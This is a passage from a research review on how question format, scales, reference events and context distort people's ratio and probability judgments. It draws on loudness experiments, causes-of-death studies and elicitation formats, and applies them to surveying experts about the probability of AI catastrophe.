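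The same doubt applies to the 1-to-9 scale of the analytic hierarchy process. The process treats a 3 as "three times as probable", but the scale's verbal labels look like categories. If an expert spaces the labels evenly, as people tend to with rating scales, the answers are not ratios.

### Context, range and the meaning of "half as loud"

Stevens treated his listeners' numbers as accurate measures of their sensations. The psychologist E. C. Poulton, who spent years cataloguing biases in such experiments, thought this was a mistake because the numbers depend on which stimuli the experimenter presents.

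One of these biases is that people tend to use a similar spread of numbers whether the stimuli cover a wide range or a narrow one. Suppose a listener always gives the softest tone 1 and the loudest 30. If the loudest tone is a thousand times as intense as the softest, the exponent is 0.49. If it is a million times as intense, the exponent is 0.25, although the listener's hearing has not changed. Real listeners do use a wider spread of numbers for a wider range, but not by enough to keep the exponent constant. An expert judging a list of hazards might likewise give similar ratios whether the hazards differ tenfold or a millionfold.

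Another is contraction bias, in which people overestimate small stimuli and underestimate large ones. It also makes results depend on which side of the comparison people control. Listeners keep the numbers too close together when they choose numbers to match tones, and keep the tones too close together when they adjust tones to match numbers. The second method therefore makes loudness seem to grow faster with intensity, and Stevens found that it could give an exponent at least twice as large as the first.

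Judging ratios directly doesn't avoid these problems. In *Some Statistical Aspects of Half-Loudness Judgments*, Garner (1952) asked 18 observers to turn tones down until they sounded half as loud. Some observers consistently turned the tones down much further than others did. These differences accounted for 35% of the variance in how far observers turned the tones down, while the level of the original tone accounted for a quarter.

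In a later experiment, Garner showed that context could easily shift this judgment. Three groups judged which tones were half as loud as a 90-decibel tone. One group heard comparison tones between 55 and 65 decibels, another between 65 and 75, and the third between 75 and 85. Each group chose tones near the middle of its own range, at about 60, 70 and 80 decibels. On Stevens's scale, these tones are an eighth, a quarter and a half as loud as the original. People who meant to report a ratio were largely reporting the middle of the range they heard. Reference events that all lie at one end of the probability scale could influence an expert in the same way.

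Even paired comparisons depend somewhat on context. *The Contingency of Perceptual Processing* found in two experiments that the set of intensities listeners had been hearing changed which 500 Hz tone sounded as loud as a given 2,500 Hz tone. The shift appeared in direct comparisons as well as in numerical ratings, so the way people use numbers can't fully explain it.

### One operation or two

In 1961 the psychometrician Warren Torgerson suggested that people perceive only one relation between two stimuli, and that they call it a ratio or a difference depending on what the experimenter asks for.

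This can be tested, because ratios and differences can rank the same pairs differently. Suppose one pair of tones has loudnesses of 2 and 1, and another has 9 and 6. The first pair has the larger ratio (2 against 1.5), but the second has the larger difference (3 against 1). People who can judge both relations should therefore rank the pairs differently when asked about ratios than when asked about differences. Michael Birnbaum and colleagues tested this with loudness, heaviness and other qualities, and people mostly gave the same ranking for both questions.

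Birnbaum concluded that people asked for a ratio subtract instead, then pick a number to match the difference they perceive, such as 2 for a modest difference and 8 for a large one. In a few experiments, though, such as those on judging distances between places from memory, people did use two operations, subtracting for differences and dividing for ratios. Distances have an obvious zero, which may make true ratio judgments possible.

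Probabilities have a zero too, so it isn't clear which result applies to them. If people subtract, how much this distorts their answers depends on the scale they have in mind. Someone who thinks of probability in roughly logarithmic terms gets the right kind of answer by subtracting, since the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. The unit is still unknown, so this expert's "ten times" might mean a factor of 4 or a factor of 40. Subtracting on the ordinary percentage scale is worse, because the difference between 1% and 0.01% is almost the same as that between 1% and 0.0001%.

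### Do judged ratios multiply?

Louis Narens, a mathematical psychologist, worked out in 1996 what must be true of people's answers before anyone can treat them as ratios. Two of his conditions are easy to test with a volume control:

- **Commutativity.** Making a tone twice as loud and then making the result three times as loud should end at the same level as tripling first and doubling second.
- **Multiplicativity.** Both routes should end at the same level as making the original tone six times as loud in one go.

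If the first condition holds, along with some technical assumptions, "twice as loud" and "three times as loud" each stand for some fixed ratio. The second condition must also hold for "twice" to mean 2 and "three times" to mean 3. This second condition is the loudness version of the coherence test that ratios multiply.

Wolfgang Ellermeier and Günther Faulhammer tested both conditions at the University of Regensburg in 2000, on themselves and eight students. Listeners heard a half-second tone at 40 or 55 decibels and adjusted a second tone until it sounded two, three, five, six or seven times as loud. In other trials, the first tone was one whose loudness the listener had already doubled or tripled. Each person made every adjustment 15 times.

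Commutativity, meaning that the order of two loudness adjustments doesn't affect the final level, held in 17 of 19 tests. Multiplicativity, meaning that two successive adjustments give the same level as a single adjustment by their product, failed in 16 of the 17 tests where it still made sense to check. One typical listener, starting from 40 decibels, reached about 86.5 decibels with the two steps in one order and 86.9 in the other, but only 81.9 when asked for six times the loudness at once. On average, the two-step adjustments ended about 5 decibels higher than the single adjustment, roughly five just-noticeable differences, and even exceeded the level that people chose for seven times as loud.

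To check whether the gap arose because two adjustments build up more error than one, two of the listeners first matched the standard tone and then made the result six times as loud, so that both routes had two steps. The gap remained. A parallel study of brightness found that commutativity held for 8 of 11 people and multiplicativity failed for 9 of the 10 it could test. Karin Zimmer found the same pattern in 2005 when she asked listeners for fractions of a loudness instead of multiples.

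So people's ratio answers have a structure, but the numbers in them don't multiply as they do in arithmetic. Extrapolating from the Regensburg averages, the level that listeners reached by doubling and tripling would correspond to about nine times as loud, rather than six. An expert who judged probabilities this way would call event A twice as probable as B, B three times as probable as C, and A about nine times as probable as C.

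Fitting weights to these answers would not fully correct them. Applying geometric means to 2, 3 and 9 makes A about 7.9 times as probable as C, but the true ratio would be 6 if the first two answers were accurate. Crawford and Williams argued for the method on the assumption that errors are independent and so tend to cancel. The listeners' errors were nearly all in the same direction, and averaging would not remove the error they shared.

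A better remedy follows from commutativity. If an expert's "three times" always stands for the same ratio, an interviewer could find that ratio by asking about events of known probability, and then translate the expert's other answers. None of these experiments tried this with probabilities.

### Is every judgment relative?

Some psychologists have argued that people never judge a single stimulus absolutely, even when the task requires it. Donald Laming proposed in 1984 that people can only tell whether the current stimulus is much less than, less than, equal to, more than or much more than the one before it. This limit could explain why they can name only a handful of levels.

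Stewart and colleagues turned this idea into a model of how people identify tones. Suppose a listener has learned that the last tone was number 4. If the next one sounds about one step higher, the listener answers 5. The listener has to remember the last tone, its number and the size of a step, but needs no lasting memory of how any tone sounds. Impressions of earlier differences between tones linger and mix with the impression of the current difference. Since a jump up often follows a jump down, this usually makes the current jump seem smaller than it is.

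The model explains why answers drift toward the previous stimulus in practically every experiment of this kind. When the highest of ten tones follows the lowest, people typically place it one position too low. Stewart and Chater, in *No Unified Scales for Perceptual Magnitudes*, cite an earlier finding that the previous estimate accounted for two-thirds of the variability in loudness estimates when successive tones were similarly loud.

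They then tested what kind of stimulus serves as a reference. Twenty students identified eight tones and eight hisses by loudness, in mixed order. The previous sound influenced their judgments less when it was of the other type. They were also slightly less accurate after a sound of the other type (34% correct) than after one of the same type (36%). If the previous sound had only biased their judgments, accuracy should have risen when its influence fell. The gap is small, but it suggests that people were using the previous sound as a reference, and that a sound of the other type was a less useful one. A similar question is whether a flood or a plane crash is a useful reference for AI catastrophe.

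Other psychologists objected to the model. In *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007), Brown, Marley and Lacouture granted that it predicts most of the classic results, though not how long people take to answer. But their own participants were more accurate after large jumps between stimuli, and the model could reproduce this only by getting other effects wrong. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the improvement when fitted to individual trials, but conceded that it underestimates the size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* disputes the model's premise, reporting experiments suggesting that people find it hard to judge the difference between one item and the next. That judgment would then be an odd basis for absolute identification, which seems easier.

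When tones are unevenly spaced, knowing the size of one step is not enough to identify them. Stewart and Matthews accept in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure* that people then need long-term knowledge of how the set is laid out. Musicians with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 notes, which Miller admitted he could not explain.

The claim that all judgment is relative therefore remains unproven, but the weaker claim that recent items influence supposedly absolute answers is among the best supported in the field. It probably holds for frequencies as well as sounds, since *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* reports that earlier trials have similar effects when people judge proportions on a screen. An expert who answers a direct question about AI extinction may be comparing it with the previous question on the form, or with a figure from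 a recent conversation. A relative question at least lets the researcher choose and record the comparison.

### Probabilities as stimuli

Proportions and probabilities also have true values in many experiments. People may see a cloud of black and white dots and estimate the percentage that are black, or choose between gambles with stated chances. In 2012 Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney showed that one formula fits the errors in a wide range of such tasks:

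Lo(π) = γ·Lo(p) + (1 − γ)·Lo(p₀)

Lo stands for log-odds, p is the true probability and π is the probability that a person's answers or choices imply. The formula describes a straight line on the log-odds scale. Its slope, γ, measures how strongly people respond to changes in the true probability, and p₀ is the one probability they get right. When the slope is below 1, people overestimate probabilities below p₀ and underestimate those above it.

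With a slope of 0.5 and a p₀ of 50%, the formula replaces the odds with their square root. If the true probability is 1%, the odds change from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 10, and the person reports 9.1%. If the true probability is 0.01%, the person reports 0.99%. The second event is a hundred times less probable than the first, but the reported figures differ only ninefold.

The slope varies between tasks and people. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, most of the 22 participants overestimated small proportions and underestimated large ones, but a few did the reverse. *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, a later modeling paper from the same line of work, attributes the distortion to the limited range of log-odds that the mind can represent. If that is right, the slope is partly a range effect like those in loudness experiments.

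The pattern also appears in answers about the real world. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, reanalysed two surveys that had asked people what share of their country's population belonged to various groups. The first covered 11,527 people in 14 countries, and the second covered 38,339 people in 20. People overestimated the small groups and underestimated the large ones in 95 of 98 cases in the first survey and 19 of 20 in the second. Respondents in every country of the first survey overestimated the share of immigrants, in some cases eightfold. Commentators had blamed these overestimates on prejudice or the media.

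Landy and colleagues instead compared people's answers with what a perfectly informed person would say if that person's answers followed the log-odds line. This reduced the typical error from 17 percentage points to 6 in the first survey and from 9 to 5 in the second. Most countries' estimates of immigration were lower than the line predicted. Two caveats apply to the model, though neither makes the average estimates safer to read literally. Its fit looks somewhat better than it should because its slope and midpoint came from the same data. The surveys also averaged many people's answers, and someone estimating a group of 2% can guess 30 points too high but only 2 points too low, so random guessing alone would raise the average.

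They argue that the pull toward the middle can be rational. A person who has met almost no Cambodian Americans might suspect that their experience is unrepresentative and shift their estimate toward the size of a more typical group. This reduces the total error across many questions, even though it makes estimates for very small groups too high.

### Uncertain answers move toward the middle

On that account, the less people trust their own information, the further they should shift. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) found a similar pattern in experiments on gambles, on updating beliefs from evidence and on forecasts of economic variables. People who were less sure that their own answer was the best one responded less to the probabilities they faced and gave answers closer to an intermediate option. In an earlier version, Enke and Graeber also raised people's uncertainty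 experimentally and shifted the value they fell back on, and the answers changed as predicted. This makes it harder to attribute the result to some people being both unsure and bad with numbers.

In the simplest form of the model, the average answer is a weighted mix of the best answer and a mental default. This greatly distorts small probabilities. If the default is 50% and has a weight of one tenth, someone whose best answer is 0.1% reports 5.1%. The log-odds formula with the same weights gives 0.2%. The two models give similar results for probabilities between 10% and 90%, the range most of the experiments cover, so the experiments offer little guidance on which figure to expect from an expert who privately believes the chance is 1 in 1,000.

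AI experts are very unsure about the probability of catastrophe. If they behave like Enke and Graeber's participants, the least certain experts will give answers closest to the default, and an expert who thinks the probability is very small but doesn't know how small may write 5%. The same effect would lower the answers of experts who consider catastrophe nearly inevitable.

Comparisons could remove part of this distortion. If the log-odds line holds for two events with the same slope, subtracting one answer from the other gives

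Lo(π₁) − Lo(π₂) = γ·[Lo(p₁) − Lo(p₂)]

and p₀ disappears. The overall pull toward the middle no longer matters, although the slope still shrinks the gap, so that with a slope of 0.5 a hundredfold difference in odds looks tenfold. The order of the two events is always right.

But the slopes have to be equal, and cognitive uncertainty is a reason to expect they aren't. Suppose an expert's best judgment puts both an AI catastrophe and a well-documented industrial accident at 1 in 10,000. The expert knows the accident statistics and reports 1 in 10,000 for the accident, without distortion. The expert is much less sure about the AI catastrophe, so the slope is 0.5, and with a p₀ of 50% the reported figure is about 1%. Anyone comparing the two answers would conclude that the expert considers the AI catastrophe a hundred times as probable as the accident. The formula describes separate answers,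 so an expert who compares the two events directly might not make this error, but these experiments did not test that.

### Without a meter

All of these results depend on knowing the true value. Ellermeier and Faulhammer knew that their listeners' adjustments differed by 5 decibels because they had measured the tones, and Landy and colleagues could compare survey answers with population statistics. An unprecedented event has no known true probability, so nobody can plot experts' probabilities of AI catastrophe against the true ones and measure the slope.

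Listeners in a laboratory hear the same tone, so any disagreement between them must come from their hearing or from how they use numbers. Two AI experts can also give different probabilities because they hold different beliefs about AI.

Researchers could estimate each expert's slope from questions with known answers and use it to correct the answer about AI. The correction would depend heavily on the slope, which may not be the same for questions about AI. If p₀ is 50%, a reported 1% corresponds to an undistorted 0.32% with a slope of 0.8, but to 0.01%, about thirty times less, with a slope of 0.5. Coherence tests need no true value, but the interviewer could not use them to choose between these two corrections.

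## Experiments that check judgments against known frequencies

Public health statistics record how often people die of various causes, including rare ones, so psychologists can use them to check judgments of small probabilities. The best-known study of this kind is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). It collected paired comparisons, ratio judgments and numerical estimates for the same list of causes, so researchers can compare the formats for accuracy as well as coherence.

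### Forty-one causes of death

The list ran from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, to all diseases together, which killed about 1.7 million Americans a year. The researchers made 106 pairs from its 41 causes. The true ratios ranged from 1.25:1 (fireworks and measles) to about 100,000:1 (stroke and botulism). Participants imagined a randomly picked US resident, said which of the two causes was more likely to kill that person in the next year, and wrote down how many times more likely it was. A logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000,000 on the answer sheet gave them an idea of the numbers they might use.

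The participants were 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, whom the researchers regarded as typical of the town's best-informed citizens. On average, the students chose the right cause in 71% of pairs and the league members in 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most people chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, with some striking exceptions. They were often wrong when the difference was smaller. For example, strokes killed almost twice as many people as all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose strokes.

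The ratio judgments were much worse. The averages below are geometric means, and a figure under 1 indicates that the group got the order wrong.

| Pair | True ratio | Students | League members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle accidents to diabetes | 1.4 | 356 | 100 |
| Stroke to all accidents | 1.9 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Motor vehicle accidents to electrocution | 54 | 539 | 909 |
| Asthma to botulism | 920 | 1.5 | 9.3 |
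| Stroke to botulism | 102,000 | 106 | 468 |

The median student's ratios were off by a factor of 22.5, and the median league member's by 17.6. Both groups also tended to underestimate large ratios. In the lines that Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted to the answers, a true ratio of 1,000 to 1 corresponded to an estimate of about 70 to 1 among the students and 260 to 1 among the league members.

But the answers were fairly coherent. The 106 pairs included 18 sets of three causes in which participants judged every pair, so their choices could be circular (A more common than B, B than C, and C than A). The median participant avoided this in 17 of the 18 sets, whereas someone choosing at random would avoid it in 13 or 14. The group's average ratios were also almost perfectly consistent. Students judged accidents 26.3 times as common as stroke, and stroke 10.5 times as common as emphysema. Those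 answers imply that accidents are 276 times as common as emphysema, and the students' direct answer was 269. However, stroke was actually more common than accidents.

### Starting from one true figure

In another experiment, 74 other students estimated how many Americans died of each cause in a year. The researchers first told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were close to the truth. Because everyone had a reference event, this was not purely direct elicitation.

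Students who saw the larger figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, typically about twice as high. The estimates differed most for rare causes. The average estimate for botulism was 379 deaths in one group and 88 in the other, when the true number was 2. For all cancers, the averages were 47,523 and 43,772. Both groups ranked the causes in nearly the same order, and their average estimates had a correlation of 0.98 on a logarithmic scale.

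The estimated ratio between the two reference events also depended on which starting figure students were given. Students given the figure for motor vehicle accidents estimated 586 deaths from electrocution, which makes motor vehicle deaths 85 times as common. Those given the figure for electrocution estimated 33,884 motor vehicle deaths, or 34 times as many. The true ratio was 54. Students in the first experiment, who judged the ratio without a starting figure, put it at 539. In this case, estimating deaths from a known figure gave a more accurate ratio than asking for the ratio directly.

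That was not true of every pair. Across all 106, Lichtenstein and colleagues found neither format consistently more accurate. Ratio judgments were less accurate than numerical estimates when the true ratio was below 10 to 1, and more accurate when it was above. People underestimated differences in both formats. When true deaths rose a thousandfold, from 100 to 100,000, the curves fitted to the numerical estimates rose about 35-fold in one group and 50-fold in the other. That is only a little flatter than the students' 70 to 1 in the ratio task.

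The numerical estimates were also incoherent in a way that the comparisons could not be. In the group that started from motor vehicle accidents, the geometric mean estimates for cancer, heart disease and stroke add up to 84,091 deaths, but the geometric mean for all diseases was only 80,779. Averaging alone can't explain this, because the sum of geometric means never exceeds the geometric mean of the sums, so at least one student must have estimated more deaths from those three causes than from all diseases. Some students may have counted strokes as heart disease, but the smaller diseases on the list make up the difference if strokes are left out.

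The first experiment never paired a disease with "all disease", so its participants couldn't make this mistake. Circular answers were impossible for students who wrote numbers. The study therefore can't show which format produces more coherent judgments.

### Errors that survive a change of format

People also made similar errors about particular causes, whichever group they were in and however researchers asked the question. After adjusting for the general tendency to make differences too small, the students' and league members' errors on the pairs had a correlation of 0.90. For the two groups that gave numbers, the correlation was 0.91. Relative to their general pattern, students rated floods, tornadoes and motor vehicle accidents too high, and asthma, diabetes and stroke too low.

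Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people judge a cause by how easily examples come to mind, and that news coverage makes some examples easier to recall. Over 184 days, the local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide, although suicide was more common. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) disputes that news coverage has this effect, arguing that the media are biased but people's minds are not.

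Warning people about the problem did not help. The researchers told 30 students that memorable and well-publicised causes tend to seem more common than they are, and asked them to correct for this. These students did no better than students who were not warned. In another test, students saw 19 of the earlier average answers, were told that all of them were badly wrong, and tried to improve them. Students who also read about the likely reasons for the errors moved the answers closer to the truth in 54% of cases, compared with 52% for those who did not.

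Knowledge of the subject matters more. When Lichtenstein and colleagues repeated the ratio task with the frequency of English words, the flattening disappeared. People estimated a true ratio of 1,000 to 1 at about 2,400 to 1. Their answers about how many Americans work in various occupations were less accurate than those about words but more accurate than those about causes of death. Experience is a plausible explanation, since people read thousands of words a day and rarely encounter deaths. The answers about words also show that people will write large ratios when they believe them.

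Word frequencies also provide some of the better evidence for ratio questions. In 1971 the psychologist John Carroll asked people for numerical estimates of how often words occur. In the line fitted to his data, a thousandfold difference in actual frequency corresponds to only about a 55-fold difference in the estimates. A later experiment that asked for ratios found no such compression. But it included only 12 of Carroll's 60 words and used different participants, so the question format may not fully explain the difference in results.

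### Four ways to ask how deadly a disease is

Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, kept the subject fixed and varied only the question. They asked 158 people how likely someone is to die from each of 20 conditions, ranging from dental problems to cancer, if that person already has it. Each participant answered one of four versions, which for influenza were roughly these:

- **Death rate.** Of every 100,000 people who have influenza, how many die of it?
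- **Number of deaths.** Last year 80 million people had influenza. How many died of it?
- **Survivors per death.** For each person who dies of influenza, how many have it and survive?
- **Number of survivors.** In a normal year 5,000 people die of influenza. How many have it and survive?

All four answers convert into deaths per 100,000 people affected, and someone with a settled view would give the same rate each time. The group averages were far apart:

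| Condition | Death rate | Number of deaths | Survivors per death | Number of survivors | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 10,889 | 10,475 | 160 | 21,749 | 37,500 |
| Car accidents | 6,195 | 3,272 | 31 | 6,813 | 2,500 |
| Diabetes | 487 | 101 | 52 | 5,666 | 800 |
| Skin diseases | 63 | 4 | 6 | 641 | 30 |
| Mumps | 44 | 114 | 19 | 4 | 12 |
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 6 |

For diabetes, the answers ranged from seven times too high to fifteen times too low. For car accidents, the highest average was 220 times the lowest. A researcher could have concluded that the public overestimates or underestimates these dangers, depending on which question they asked.

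Answers to the question about the number of deaths came closest to the statistics, with the group average off by a factor of 2.6 for a typical condition. The average was off by a factor of 3.3 when the question asked for the death rate, 3.5 for the number of survivors and 5.6 for survivors per death. Opposite errors partly cancel in these averages. Individual answers were off by a factor of about 10 in the first three formats and 33 in the last.

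Asking for survivors per death produced the least accurate answers, and this format is the most like 1-in-X. If 1 in 50 patients dies, the right answer is 49. People who answered in this format also agreed least about which conditions were deadliest. For cancer, their average implied about 600 survivors for every death, when the statistical figure was about two. A reluctance to write large numbers can't explain this, since it would have made the estimates too low. Fischhoff and MacGregor considered several other explanations and found none that covered all four formats.

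The figures supplied in the question seem to explain part of the pattern. Participants who estimated deaths were told that about 120,000 people had mumps and 6 million had skin diseases. Their average answers work out at about 140 deaths from mumps and 240 from skin diseases, which makes the implied death rate 28 times as high for mumps. Those who estimated survivors were told that 15 people died of mumps and 1,800 of skin diseases. Their answers imply roughly 400,000 survivors of mumps and 300,000 of skin diseases, which makes the implied death rate 160 times as high for skin diseases. In both cases the answers differed much less between the two diseases than the supplied figures did, so the supplied figures largely determined the result.

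Mumps and skin diseases were an extreme case, and the overall ranking was much more stable. Rank correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 between formats, and from 0.82 to 0.86 between each format and the statistics. Nobody in this study compared one disease with another, so absolute questions alone can produce a fairly stable ranking.

Fischhoff and MacGregor repeated the experiment with ten of the conditions, and the formats again ranked in the same order from highest to lowest estimates. This time they told participants the correct figures and, an hour later, unexpectedly asked for them again. The typical error in the survivors-per-death group fell from a factor of 10.5 to 2.6, about as low as in the other groups. People can evidently learn from numbers in this form even though they are bad at estimating them.

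### Probabilities built from ratios

The most direct test of relative elicitation is *Eliciting subjective probabilities through pair-wise comparisons* (Por and Budescu, 2017). Participants judged joint events, such as a sunny day on which the stock market also rises. Combining sun or no sun with a rise or no rise gives four possible outcomes, which form six pairs. For each pair, participants said which outcome was more likely and by how much. Geometric means of these ratios gave each outcome a weight, and the weights can be scaled to add up to 100%.

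Participants in the first study judged real events both by giving ratios and by giving probabilities directly. In the second study they first learned how often various hypothetical pairs of events occurred, so the researchers knew the right answers exactly. Por and Budescu found that the estimates from ratios were significantly more accurate than the direct ones in both studies.

An earlier dissertation by Por (2013), *Improving the assessment of subjective probabilities of joint and conditional events*, reports four studies in which asking people to state probabilities directly was generally the worst method tested for both accuracy and internal consistency. In one study, participants went back to review their direct answers more often than their comparisons, but this did not make the direct answers more accurate.

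The advantage in consistency is partly automatic, because scaled weights must add up to 100% and directly stated probabilities often don't. Scaling may also explain some of the advantage in accuracy. In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019) adjusted answers in both formats to obey the rules of probability and found that this always improved accuracy. A fair comparison would therefore scale the direct answers too. Por did so in two of the four studies, but we can't tell from the poor results of unscaled direct answers how much of the gain came from making comparisons.

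Fan and colleagues also found about the same degree of overconfidence in both formats. People with more coherent answers tended to be more accurate, and Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) report in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* that other recent work has found the same. Giving those people more weight therefore improved the group's estimates, but it helped less on questions unrelated to those used to set the weights. So an AI expert's coherence on other topics may be only a weak guide to their accuracy on AI catastrophe.

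A second dissertation extended the ratio method to quantities that can take any value within a range. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities of Bounded Continuous Distributions* (Fan, 2019) divided the range into intervals and had participants compare every pair of intervals. The resulting probabilities were more accurate than direct estimates and depended less on where the boundaries between intervals were.

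These results are encouraging for relative questions, but they concern common events such as sunny days and rising markets. An expert using the same method to get a probability of AI catastrophe would have to compare catastrophe with "no catastrophe", which might be 50 or 5,000 times as probable. The participants who judged causes of death had to estimate ratios of that size and were typically wrong by a factor of about 20.

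Recent experiments suggest that other ways of grading belief have their own coherence problems. In *What I Disbelieve*, Go and Anderson (2026) asked people to grade their disbelief in whole numbers, starting at 0 for no disbelief. In a learning task, these grades followed the objective probabilities more closely than the participants' probability estimates did. But when people graded "A or B", they tended to average their grades for A and B. Someone who gives A a 2 and B a 4 would then give "A or B" a 3. This fails the first test of coherence, because the person disbelieves "A or B" more than A alone.

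### Extreme odds

Ratio questions and the 1-in-X format both let people write numbers as large as they like, and people who give extreme numbers can be overconfident. In earlier experiments by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977), participants chose answers to factual questions and stated how sure they were of each. Those who gave extreme odds were wrong far more often than the odds implied, and participants were willing to bet money on their stated confidence.

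People were also overconfident when they used percentages. When they said they were 100% certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time. But odds let them add precision that their knowledge did not support. Someone who gives odds of 1,000 to 1 but is right only four times out of five on such questions understates the chance of error by a factor of 200. With the same record, odds of a million to one would understate it by a factor of 200,000.

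An expert who feels sure that AI will not cause a catastrophe might likewise write 0% or 1% on a percentage form. On an open-ended form, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million may both seem to express that feeling, although they differ by a factor of 10,000. The open-ended form lets experts with reasons for a very small probability state it, but experts without such reasons may also write very small numbers.

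### Why order survives better than ratios or levels

In 1972 Judith Selvidge had five people rank accidents and crimes by frequency and then estimate how often each occurred. Their rankings were fairly accurate, but their estimates were poor. Lichtenstein and colleagues, and Fischhoff and MacGregor, later found the same pattern with far more people, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one questionnaire.

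*Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) suggests that comparative judgments may be robust because small random changes rarely alter them. If cancer is a thousand times as deadly as influenza, a person can be wrong by a factor of ten about each and still put them in the right order. The most common of the causes of death was more than 800,000 times as frequent as the rarest, so even crude knowledge was enough to rank most of them. The students' poor results on ratios below 2 to 1 suggest that experts' rankings would be much less reliable for hazards they consider about equally probable.

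Taking the ratio of two estimates cancels the errors they share. This largely happened with cancer and car accidents in Fischhoff and MacGregor's study, where both estimates varied more than a hundredfold between formats but their ratio stayed between 1.8 and 5.2. The ratio was still always too small, since cancer was 15 times as deadly according to the statistics. With mumps and skin diseases, the ratio varied more than the estimates themselves, and which of the two came out deadlier depended on the format.

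The absolute level of the estimates was their least reliable feature. For motor vehicle accidents, the estimate was 31 deaths per 100,000 under one wording of the question and 6,813 under another. Giving people a true reference figure had limited benefit. In both groups that received one, the average estimate for a typical cause was still wrong by a factor of about five.

### From familiar deaths to an unprecedented event

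The league members' results are a small test of whether being well informed improves answers, which matters because AI experts know far more about AI than students know about botulism. General knowledge helped the league members with order but did little for their ratios. They did better than the students at choosing the more common cause in 80 of the 106 pairs, but their average ratios were closer to the truth in only 62, which could easily be chance.

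Feedback seems to help more. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, notes that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. All of them regularly find out whether they were right. No AI researcher has had such feedback on judgments about AI catastrophe, so in this respect AI researchers are more like the students than the forecasters.

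Some of these effects could be weaker in experts than in students. Por found that people with poor numerical skills gave more accurate answers to ratio questions than to direct questions. AI researchers are used to probabilities and large numbers, so they may gain less from comparisons and be less easily confused by a question about survivors per death.

The students' errors came partly from uneven memories of real deaths. An AI catastrophe has no past cases, so experts have to rely on arguments, smaller incidents and imagined scenarios. A vivid scenario might make catastrophe seem more probable, much as publicity might make tornado deaths seem more common, but these experiments did not test such judgments. They also give no reason to think that the absolute level is easier to judge without past cases. The students' estimates changed severalfold with the question even though they had some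 real deaths to go on.

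## Experiments on response scales, reference events and lists of outcomes

The students' estimates of deaths depended on how researchers worded the question. Answers also shift with presentation, such as the scale people mark, the other events printed beside it and the number of outcomes listed. Reference events matter most for this report because relative elicitation usually needs them to produce an absolute probability. They could give people a sense of scale, or just pull answers toward the probabilities of those events.

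### When 50% means "I don't know"

In several surveys from the 1990s, suspiciously many people answered 50% when asked to estimate the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, attributed this to the open-ended format, in which people can write any number. When they offered people a scale with explicit response options instead, the excess disappeared. They concluded that some people write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", in the everyday sense of having no idea.

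When some people answer 50% because they have no idea, the effect on the results depends on how researchers summarise the answers. Suppose 90 people put an event at 2% and another 10 answer 50% for this reason. The mean is 6.8%, but the median is still 2%. If the 90 had answered 0.01%, the mean would be about 5%, or 500 times their answer.

Researchers can't simply delete answers of 50% about AI catastrophe, because some experts may really think it as likely as not. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, looked for ways to redistribute the excess 50% answers over the rest of the scale. It may be easier to ask people what they meant. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not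 know the chances. A survey of AI experts could easily add the same question.

Visual scales, on which people mark a point on a line from 0% to 100%, also reduce these answers. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly assigned people in a representative Dutch sample to an open-ended question, a line, or a line with a magnifier that appeared when they clicked on it. Both visual scales produced fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% than the open-ended question, especially among people with weak numerical skills. Answers in all three formats correlated with people's health and health behaviour. Where the formats differed, the visual scales seemed slightly better.

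Part of that reduction could come from people setting the slider imprecisely. *Touching beliefs*, which compares a slider with a method that uses beans to express probabilities, points out that someone who wants to answer 50% may stop the slider at 49% by mistake. Its analysis therefore allows a margin of 2.5 percentage points around such answers. This kind of mistake can't explain the 1999 result, though, because participants in those studies chose from explicit options.

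People also tend to use the whole length of a line. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, users of avalanche forecasts gave median answers of 5, 22, 50, 70 and 90 for the five danger levels. These are roughly evenly spaced, as one would expect if people mostly spread five labels over the available scale. The slider took only whole numbers, and the researchers suspected that the slider made answers near 1 harder to give, particularly on a phone.

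### More room below 1%

In 2000 Steven Woloshin and colleagues tested a scale with a drawing of a magnifying glass at its lower end. The glass showed the range from 0% to 1% on a logarithmic scale. They asked 100 veterans and family members and 107 university staff and students to judge the probability of six events on this scale, on two ordinary lines and in a "1 in x" format, and to repeat the task about two weeks later.

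For the rarest event, becoming the parent of sextuplets, the median estimate of the chance was about 1 in 100 on an ordinary line and 1 in 100,000 with the magnifier. The magnifier did not change answers about common events, such as catching a cold in the next year.

The experiment shows that people will give very small probabilities when the scale has room for them, but not whether those probabilities are more accurate. Woloshin and colleagues measured validity by checking whether people's answers put the six events in the same order as their direct rankings. The correlation was 0.72 for the magnifier and about the same for the ordinary lines. But answers can match the rankings even if the probabilities are all too high or too low.

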